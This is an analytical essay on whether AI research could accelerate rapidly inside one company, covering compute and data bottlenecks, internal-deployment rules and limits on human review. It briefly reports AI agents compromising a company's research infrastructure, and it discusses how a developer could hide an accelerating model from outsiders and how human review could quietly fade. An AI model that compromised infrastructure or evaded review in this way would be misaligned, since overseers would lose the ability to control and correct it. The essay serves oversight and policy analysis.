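If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the workforce already gets nearly all the available gain, so further increases hardly matter. Forethought assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 in its forecasts, and the Redwood Research formula that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 uses the same value. At an elasticity of 1, limited compute slows research, but more labour can still speed it up.

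An elasticity of 0.8 rules out an endless explosion but still allows a temporary burst. Suppose an overnight 11-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress 11-fold, and each later doubling of software quality halves the pace because ideas get harder to find. If software quality was doubling every 4.5 months before the jump, the company would make about 16 months' worth of progress in the first six months and then be back to its old pace. Those six months could still catch people unprepared, but the danger would fade without intervention.

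### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. If computation becomes cheaper compared with researchers, and companies respond by using far more of it per employee, that suggests compute can stand in for labour. If they keep using the two in much the same proportion, they probably need both. Whitfill and Wu estimated

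log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

for each company and year. The price of computation had fallen dramatically compared with wages, and compute per employee had soared. The result was an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of its largest models that a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Computation got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as people usually do with things they can't replace. The estimated elasticity was −0.10,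 which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu show that, if so, a software intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. A fixed number of human researchers could then set one off too, which they consider fairly implausible.

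There are reasons to distrust both estimates. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the raw-compute version, but they point out that if that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change the result, and doing so changes it completely. In one of their checks, calculating chip prices differently also lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold.

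The version with full-size experiments rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of that gap. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong. The 27 observations in total are too few to show which version is more accurate.

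AI researchers seem to think compute matters less than the pessimistic estimate implies. Forethought reports that researchers told the *AI 2027* team their progress would be about 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, whereas Redwood Research's formula implies 65%. But a workforce of 20 million would leave each researcher with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the compute researchers have now. No one has worked under those conditions, and the first tenfold cut probably removes the least useful experiments.

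Companies could get much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute. This would be expensive, but less so with AI agents in place of the extra staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Getting more from each experiment

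People who expect a rapid explosion reply that a better workforce would need less compute for each discovery. In the simplest version of this reply, software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs, since a more efficient training method lets the same chips train more models of a given ability. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same method also makes the company's largest models more capable for the same compute. If experiments have to keep up with the largest models, the company can run no more experiments than before.

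Learning from smaller experiments would help more. Researchers already train small models of increasing size and use the trend to predict how a large one will perform. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand useful experiments with the computing power previously needed for one. The historical data already reflect today's skill at this, so that skill doesn't change their conclusion, but a workforce that kept getting better at it would. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly find better ways to extrapolate, but they accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

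Some improvements may have no effect at all at small scales. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms make better models. Once A is larger, further improvements do nothing until the company gets more compute, however many researchers it has. They also give a more hopeful explanation for why recent algorithms have worked best at large scale, which is that companies were looking for exactly those algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones and find them.

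AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently an AI system's choices use experiment compute, compared with those of human experts. Claude Opus 5.0 got more out of its compute when it spent more tokens on thinking. In one setup, the model had to generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed the conditions for stopping an experiment early. This is direct evidence that thinking can replace some experiments, but it doesn't establish how many a workforce 10,000 times as large could replace, because even very long pauses for thought are a small change by comparison.

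Some current AI agents aren't limited by compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent much more powerful chips for eight research tasks, but an automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent designed poor experiments, and running them faster didn't make them better. Automated reviewers in the study gave AI-written papers higher scores than human reviewers did. As agents learn to design better experiments, the supply of chips will presumably matter more.

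According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms. That is about two years of progress if software has been improving threefold a year, whereas Forethought expects several successive tenfold improvements. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right, the world could still have a frightening few months, because two years of progress might arrive very quickly.

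Lambert's doubts are about the research itself, which the Interconnects essay describes as messy work that depends on looking through data, building intuitions and launching large runs on a hunch. AI systems are good at quickly trying many small changes to improve one score. This makes a model somewhat better, but Lambert doubts that it would ever have led anyone to try training GPT-3. While developing the Tülu 3 open models, researchers found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that steadily raising a score could not have produced.

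In a comment below the essay, someone who thinks a rapid explosion is likely replies that *AI 2027* already allows for this, since its 25-fold speed-up comes only from systems that beat people at the whole job, including the messy parts. The commenter expected the earlier coding systems to make research about three times as fast, compared with five times in the scenario. The reply is fair, since nobody in the exchange thinks faster coding can produce a 25-fold speed-up. But it doesn't show that AI will soon be good at the messy parts, and while people still do them, the number of AI copies matters much less.

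### Work that stays with people

If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can become at most ten times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a formula for this from computer design, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. When AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the total speed-up is 9.2. When AI does it instantly, the speed-up is 10. A company that adds another ten million copies at that point gains almost nothing, but if it automates half of the remaining work, the limit doubles to 20.

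Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds a third quantity to this formula, the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law describes the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every project needs the same proportion of slow work as before. Researchers have some choice about how much slow work they do. If human judgement is scarce and AI labour plentiful, a company can run projects that need less judgement, or have AI prepare ten options in detail so that a person can choose between them quickly.

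Tadepalli builds this flexibility into a model of AI research. If people have to do a share h of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. With no flexibility, σ is zero, and when people do a tenth of the work, the limit is the familiar factor of ten. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370. The "tenfold at most" rule is therefore right only if the company cannot rearrange its work at all. But nobody has measured this flexibility for AI research, and Tadepalli borrowed the 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

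The share of work that only people can do is also shrinking. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still do 10% of the work, one doubling reduces that to 4% and another to 1.6%, and even the strict limit on speedup from Amdahl's law rises from 10 times to 25 times and then to about 60 times.

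Tadepalli uses an estimate that only about 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from software. Without more compute, each doubling would therefore take roughly nine months at the recent pace of software progress. If that progress were already ten times as fast, each doubling would take about one month. So if humans still had to do a tenth of the work, that could slow the start of an explosion considerably without delaying it for long.

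Making AI able to do more tasks is not enough, because the company's chips then have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. AI also has to need less computing power to run, which has the same effect as adding more AI researchers. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Even with no flexibility between tasks, the same inputs give a capability return of about 1.35. In 37% of the simulations, capability grew fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not, while the reverse happened in 7%.

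On these figures, tasks that resist automation are a less likely obstacle than the cost of running AI. But the figures treat the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a grader can check. An experienced person may need only an afternoon to decide that a line of research is a dead end, and AI might still be bad at this when it can write code that would take a person a month. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the related possibility of an "abstraction barrier", where systems trained mainly on human work cannot get beyond the concepts people already have. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its results apply only if experiments are not the bottleneck.

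Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, which avoids having to describe every task. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over those 16 points, as the staff reported in a survey, productivity rose about 9% per point. Kwa's more cautious estimate of 2.5 times implies about 6% per point. To meet the 15% threshold over all 16 points, AI would have had to make the staff more than nine times as productive.

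These are averages over more than a year, and the newest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon. Their threshold is a rough calculation that assumes software and research effort have both been tripling every year. It also applies only at a given moment, so progress could start to accelerate and then stop when it reaches a bottleneck.

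They call this a growth spurt, and consider it very likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute. If AI reduces one to almost no compute and cannot improve the other, training becomes nearly twice as efficient and then stops improving. Some parts also have a natural limit. Code that uses chips at 50% of their theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast, even with millions of programmers working on it.

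The largest early gains will probably come where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, rather than in designing new kinds of model. For the first few months, such a spurt could look just like the beginning of a software intelligence explosion, even to people inside the company. To tell the difference, they would have to know which parts of the work AI was improving and what share of the total resources the other parts used.

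## Whether it could happen inside a company without outside feedback

The idea that runaway progress could happen in secret inside a company, without outside feedback, combines two separate claims: that AI systems could keep improving without new data from the rest of the world, and that the rest of the world would not see it happening. A company could buy data from thousands of experts without telling anyone what it was building, or it could need nothing from outside and still publish its results every week. Needing outside data would make the acceleration take longer. Secrecy would not change how long it takes, but it would leave people outside the company less of that time to act.

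### Why AI research suits a closed loop

An AI company already has the chips, the code and the quick way to check whether a change has helped that an AI system needs to improve AI, whereas a system that designs medicines needs laboratories, patients and years of trials. Because all the work happens on its own computers, the company can also see exactly where agents keep failing and build practice tasks to correct those failures.

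Leading AI companies still rely on outside data to improve their models. Their spending on it has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. They pay experts to demonstrate their work step by step, and they buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training material.

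Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. Forethought worries least about the amount of data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Some new methods work better at ever larger scales, which could plausibly block an explosion, but Forethought counts that as a shortage of compute.

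Improving the quality of the data would be harder. So far, companies have mostly done this by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts for good demonstrations and have models rebuild software that people wrote. An AI that is better than the experts would have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by working on a problem for a long time and training its successor on the result. Forethought thinks this would work, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. But it costs more than copying an expert. Much of the past progress that forecasters credit to better algorithms may have come from better data. If so, forecasts that extrapolate that progress, including Forethought's own, overestimate how fast AI will improve.

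New methods also lack the written material that models learn from. Today's models learned about the transformer design from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, and they need far more examples than a person does to master a new idea. If AI researchers invent a replacement for the transformer, nobody else will have written about it, and the next models may understand it less well than the old design. AI could then fall behind human researchers on the methods it invented, even if it matches them on older ones. AI systems could overcome this by generating a large and varied set of examples, or by finding ways to learn from fewer. Forethought calls the effort this would take the paradigm tax.

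Forethought expects these problems to lengthen each step by roughly the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, the compounding example takes a little over two years instead of 17 months. Progress still accelerates, because each doubling still takes about 76% as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

This argument works only if the handicap stays about the same size. In the 17-month illustration, a handicap that grew by 31% with every doubling of software quality would cancel the acceleration. The handicap might grow because the systems move further from anything people have written or can check. It might also shrink, as Forethought expects the paradigm tax to do once AI can learn from as few examples as people do.

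A company could measure the paradigm tax on a small model by removing everything about one established technique from the training data except the original paper, then testing how well the model uses that technique. Without such experiments, "less than double" is an informed guess.

### What might still have to come from outside

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that AI research depends on skills people learn only through experience, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, and Reed doubts that recording people at work would capture it quickly. He argues that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, their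 first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects such delays to prolong the acceleration by several years.

The TSMC example concerns a slower loop, because making chips is not part of a software intelligence explosion. But the objection is strong when applied to judging which ideas are promising, which is part of one. A company can record its own researchers without outside help, but it may take months to learn whether a decision to pursue a new kind of model was right, and companies make few such decisions. An AI therefore has little to practise on, compared with the huge number of programming problems it can attempt and score within minutes.

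Peter McIntyre says a shortage of human experts limits how fast anyone can build reinforcement learning environments. He runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading AI companies. The company has been making environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Designing the tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks, and the supply of them is limited. McIntyre has a commercial interest in the value of this expertise, but he also knows the work first-hand. The shortage should ease as AI gets better at designing the tasks, though nobody knows how soon.

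Other sceptics in Transformer's report mainly discuss the wider economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. The AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but self-driving has taken decades because safety limits how fast a car can learn by trial and error. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI with no experience outside a data centre could run a hospital, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could keep getting better at AI research.

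Forethought also accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on coding but little that demonstrates good research judgement. What models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers rather poorly to other tasks. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about what would happen after full automation. A delay before that point would give people longer to watch AI get better at research, while a delay afterwards would make the acceleration itself last longer.

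After an intelligence explosion, AI would still need outside data to do most jobs other than AI research. Forethought estimates that, for any one job, 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing cameras could supply about 300 years of experience in four months. A company collecting data on that scale would have to recruit widely and negotiate with firms that guard their records. People would notice, but by then AI research would already have advanced far.

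### What outsiders miss when a model stays inside

Once a company releases a model, customers report what it does, independent researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, produces none of this outside feedback. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders then learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the world's most advanced AI systems would first be used inside the companies developing them.

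Evidence that appears after a model's release can change an expert's assessment of its risk. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, it agreed with the conclusion because of such evidence. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence Anthropic originally gave.

Outsiders may not learn of a new model until weeks after its developer has begun using it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Even then, only a small group of cybersecurity partners received it, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The pace of Anthropic's public releases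 also seemed to jump with Mythos Preview, so anyone who relied on public announcements learned of that jump at least six weeks after Anthropic's staff could have.

The gap between internal use and public release varies a lot. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the gap has shortened since then, though its exact length is often unknown. Internal use may not have a clear starting date. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic's account of giving staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, with more people using them over time.

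Companies may also start to hold models back for longer. Delaney and colleagues expect them to become more reluctant to release a model that greatly speeds up AI research, because competitors could use it to speed up their own research.

### Rules on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly cover internal use. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so companies must publish a transparency report only for models they release. But large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also review their safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary of these risks every three months or on "another reasonable schedule".

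Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in the two laws. Neither defines "extensively", so each company decides when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Many small changes could therefore add up to a much more capable system without triggering one. The state receives summaries instead of test results and has no independent way to check them. New York makes large developers register, so officials know whom to ask but not which models those companies are running. California has no register, but unlike New York's law, its law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report concerns.

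These laws also address catastrophic risk, not the speed of research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) find in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed over to AI. A company whose research had become ten times as fast could presumably obey both laws without telling anyone, if it judged the risks acceptable.

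Pistillo calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. The Act applies to developers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that this could cover a foreign company whose staff in an EU office use an internal system. But it is unclear how courts would interpret "in the Union", and leading American companies do much of their research in the United States. The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think the exemption should not apply when AI helps to develop commercial models.

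The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with automated research. Signatories must assess whether their models can automate AI research and development. For each model, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they have used the model to develop other models and outlines how they plan to develop it over the next six months. A regulator could learn a good deal from several such reports about how much of AI development was automated.

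However, companies must submit this report only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for purely internal models, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Pistillo argues that "placing on the market" could include use in the developer's own business, and the European Commission's guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example. If that interpretation prevails, the AI Office could receive a detailed report while a model is still internal.

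A company that followed every rule could still tell outsiders about rapid AI progress too late for them to act. In 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the law firms Mintz (2026) and Steptoe (2026). An audit can verify what a company says about itself, but a great deal could happen in the year between audits. The table shows how much progress would occur during delays of various lengths if AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today.

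| How outsiders would find out | Delay | Progress in that time, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident, New York | 72 hours | 1 month |
| Report of a critical safety incident, California | 15 days | 5 months |
| Public announcement, as with Mythos Preview | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Quarterly summary, California and New York | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Annual audit, Illinois | 1 year | 10 years |

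Incident reports reach outsiders fastest, but they would not cover an acceleration that goes smoothly. If full automation made software progress eight times as fast overnight, the pace could rise another tenfold in about two months, which is less than the time between two quarterly summaries.

### What companies reveal voluntarily

Companies currently publish a surprising amount about how they automate their research. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation as of November.

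But the companies measure different things at irregular intervals, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks as Anthropic, but reports how often agents succeed, not how independently they work. Averages can also mislead. If the 26% of Anthropic's research and development work that AI led in August included every task in one line of research, a complete loop could be running there despite the modest average. Anthropic says, however, that AI was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured.

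The amount of work agents do is a poor measure of the speed of progress. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI used around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. One person would need roughly 4,000 years to read the resulting text full-time, but that doesn't mean the agents did 4,000 years' worth of research.

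Companies can also stop publishing at any time, and they have the strongest reason to stop when the figures would show them pulling ahead. Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a common reporting standard. Companies would report how independently AI works on each type of task, any line of research in which AI leads every task, and how much experiment compute agents can use without human approval. They could report this to the government in confidence, which would weaken the objection that reporting helps competitors.

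### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside the company can see much more than published figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that most outside testing misses risks that depend on how a company uses its own models. It recommends giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's.

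Evaluators can already examine models before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, overlapping the weeks when Mythos Preview was available only inside Anthropic. But METR published the report in May, after Anthropic had announced the model. An evaluator may learn something weeks before the public, but this helps only if someone who can act hears about it in time.

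Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced a longer-term arrangement with METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages staff to speak to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, including information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

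These terms are generous, but the redactions could affect the information people would need about an acceleration. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. Redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped midway through the assessment.

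Other developers may make similar arrangements. According to Charnock and colleagues, chief executives of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting embedded assessments. If a company's terms let it postpone publication, a delay of a few weeks would do little harm today but could use up much of a short window.

Embedded evaluators are probably the outsiders most likely to notice an acceleration early, if someone asks them to look for one. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how companies monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, but they don't include the speed of research in this initial list. They treat what evaluators may disclose and whom they alert as questions to settle when designing each arrangement. If the actionable window is only weeks or months, a private warning to a government within days would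 be more useful than a fuller public report months later.

### Whether a company could hide the chips

An automated workforce also needs a lot of inference compute, and a company that takes it from customers risks revealing what it is doing. But it might not have to take much. On Chan and colleagues' central estimate, even a tenth of OpenAI's inference compute would run a huge workforce. Customers might notice slower answers or stricter limits, but these also occur when demand grows faster than the supply of chips. The data centres would probably use about as much electricity as before. Outsiders know how fast OpenAI's internal use of coding agents has grown only because OpenAI disclosed it.

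A shift of half the chips or more would be much harder to hide, because many customers would lose service, revenue would fall, and investors and cloud suppliers would want to know why. A company with plenty of cash could probably give up much of its revenue if the acceleration lasted two months, but over 17 months it would need either paying customers or investors who knew enough about the plan to fund it. Some investors might agree to do so. Delaney and colleagues cite the company Safe Superintelligence when they warn that some models may never reach the public.

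A company could earn revenue without revealing its best model. It could keep selling an older model, or a weaker version of the new one, while its researchers used the strongest version internally. Customers would see upgrades of the usual size and frequency.

Many of the company's employees would know that research had suddenly sped up, and the longer this continued, the more likely one of them would be to tell someone outside. Secrecy is therefore most plausible if the acceleration lasts only weeks or a few months, which would also give outsiders the least time to act.

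## Whether research could outrun human review

Employees who can see research accelerating at their company can steer it only if they keep up with the work. Review means understanding and approving changes to code, experiments and training before they take effect. If people check every change, research can go only as fast as they can read. A company can avoid this direct limit by having people check only a sample, or by writing general rules for software to apply.

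Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat review as part of oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation increases the need for oversight because AI produces more work to check and each decision may matter more. It can also increase a company's capacity for oversight, since AI frees staff from routine work and leaves detailed logs. But a company may not use that capacity, because oversight takes time and money.

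### How much people can check

Suppose a company's staff can properly review 100 changes a day, and AI raises the number of changes from 100 to 800, in line with the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. At the same level of scrutiny, the staff can check at most one in eight, and the backlog grows by 700 a day. If changes must be reviewed in order before they take effect, one written at the end of the tenth day takes effect on the eightieth. If the staff instead review all 800 each day, a change that used to get forty minutes of attention gets five.

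Checking a sample of changes catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If staff check one change in eight at random, and always recognise a fault when they see it, they have a 12.5% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. If the same fault occurs in ten changes, they have a 74% chance of catching it at least once. Sampling can therefore show a company whether its AI systems generally write sound code, but it won't reliably stop a single serious mistake.

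The staff could also spend more of their time on review. If review used to take a tenth of their time and they now leave all their other work to AI, they could review 1,000 changes a day and keep up with the 800. But they can do this only once, and the next doubling of output, to 1,600 changes a day, would put them behind again.

Researchers might also get worse at reviewing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that those who no longer work on the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. AI research may also become harder to follow, for instance if it uses new mathematics. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

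Not every change needs careful review. Many experiments fail, and a company could review only the successful ideas before adding them to a main training run. But if the staff could review no more changes than before, they would have to let seven out of eight through unread to keep up with 800 a day. That is safe only if the staff, or the software that sorts the changes, can tell which ones matter.

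### Signs of strain

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. It added that code review had already become a bottleneck inside the company. Staff were also coming up with far more ideas, tools and projects than Anthropic could pursue.

Companies that use AI but don't develop it have run into the same problem. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that after engineers at the software company Assembled adopted coding agents, they felt much faster and wrote more code, but the company merged only slightly more changes than before. The median wait for a first review rose from three and a half hours to more than sixteen, and some engineers had dozens of changes waiting. Assembled then built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk changes. This is one executive's account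 of one company, but it shows that review can cancel most of the gain from faster coding.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked until June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but check agents' work would have had about two and a half hours to review each agent-workday. An agent may produce much more or much less in eight hours than a person does in a day, so the ratio gives only a rough idea of how much work there is to review.

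Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), by Marina Favaro and P. Wright, for the rise from 1% to 26% in the share of research done with only high-level human supervision. That share does not directly measure review, because staff could leave an AI alone for a day and then read everything it produced. Anthropic separately measures how well people oversee its agents.

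People may have supervised more work even as this category's share rose. The share outside it fell from 99% to 74%, so if the total amount of research grew by more than about a third over the same months, people were closely involved in more work in August than in March. Growth of that size seems likely given how quickly the use of agents was growing. The lightly supervised work would then have been in addition to what people were already doing.

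People also still did more than approve finished work. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September report, someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. While AI systems need this much steering to succeed, a company can't go faster simply by removing the people.

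### Review as a brake

The case for a short window has a problem even if AI systems get good enough to work without human help. If people still have to approve the work, their review slows progress and lengthens the window. Progress can run faster if they drop that requirement, but dropping it is a decision that other people could notice or forbid.

Review could cause long delays even if the company does not check every change. Suppose it does one review each time software quality doubles, and the next round of research cannot start until the review is over. The table shows how long nine doublings would take in the 17-month illustration and in the version where full automation immediately makes research eight times as fast.

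| Review for each doubling | Starting at today's pace | Starting at eight times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 2 months |
| 3 days | 18 months | 3 months |
| 2 weeks | 21 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 26 months | 11 months |

Review also limits how fast progress can become. If every doubling includes two weeks of review, doublings must be more than two weeks apart. Software currently takes about four and a half months to double, so the pace would stay just below ten times today's, or below four and a half times with a month of review. In practice, research would probably continue with the old system while people reviewed the new one, so the delays would be shorter. But the new system could not speed up the work until it passed review.

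A two-week review lengthens the slower acceleration by about a quarter and triples the length of the faster one. Review is therefore most useful when progress is fastest, which is also when it puts the company at the greatest disadvantage. In the fast case, a company that skipped the review would finish in two months, while a competitor that kept it would need six.

A leading AI company will sometimes delay its research for safety reasons, at least after a serious incident. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

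However, the company's later restrictions show how hard it is to slow research overall. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing capacity allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Some of the work on other models may have been less useful for building the next leading model, but a rule that restricts only the newest system leaves a company plenty of room to continue its research.

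### Whether review could fade without a decision

People who expect a short window can reply that competition could erode human review gradually, without any company announcing that it is abandoning review. Each step could look sensible when the company takes it. For example, a team might let AI approve spelling corrections, then small fixes, then anything that passes the tests. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that "leads", for instance by choosing the direction of research.

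Something similar has already happened with a simpler kind of approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests, and many gradually stopped paying close attention to them. The company built an "auto mode" in which classifiers, programs that sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, make most of these decisions instead.

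The Daily AI Digest reported that Anthropic would make auto mode the default for several subscription types from 14 August, a change that required no decision from most users. The newsletter said that users in a 1,053-person study had approved 97% of requests, and that auto mode matched or beat manual approval on safety in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also said that teams using auto mode shipped about 25% more code.

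If 97% of the requests were harmless, a careful user would have approved 97% of them, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. But the comparison with auto mode suggests that the manual checks added little safety, in which case removing them was reasonable. It also shows that a company can keep requiring human review after the review has stopped catching most problems. A law requiring a person to approve every change would be easy to satisfy, because the person could approve changes without reading them.

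Companies also cite review when they argue that their work is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists reviews of code changes among its "blocking interventions", along with measures such as isolating AI systems during training. If reviewers gradually stopped reading the changes, the documented procedure would stay the same but provide much less protection.

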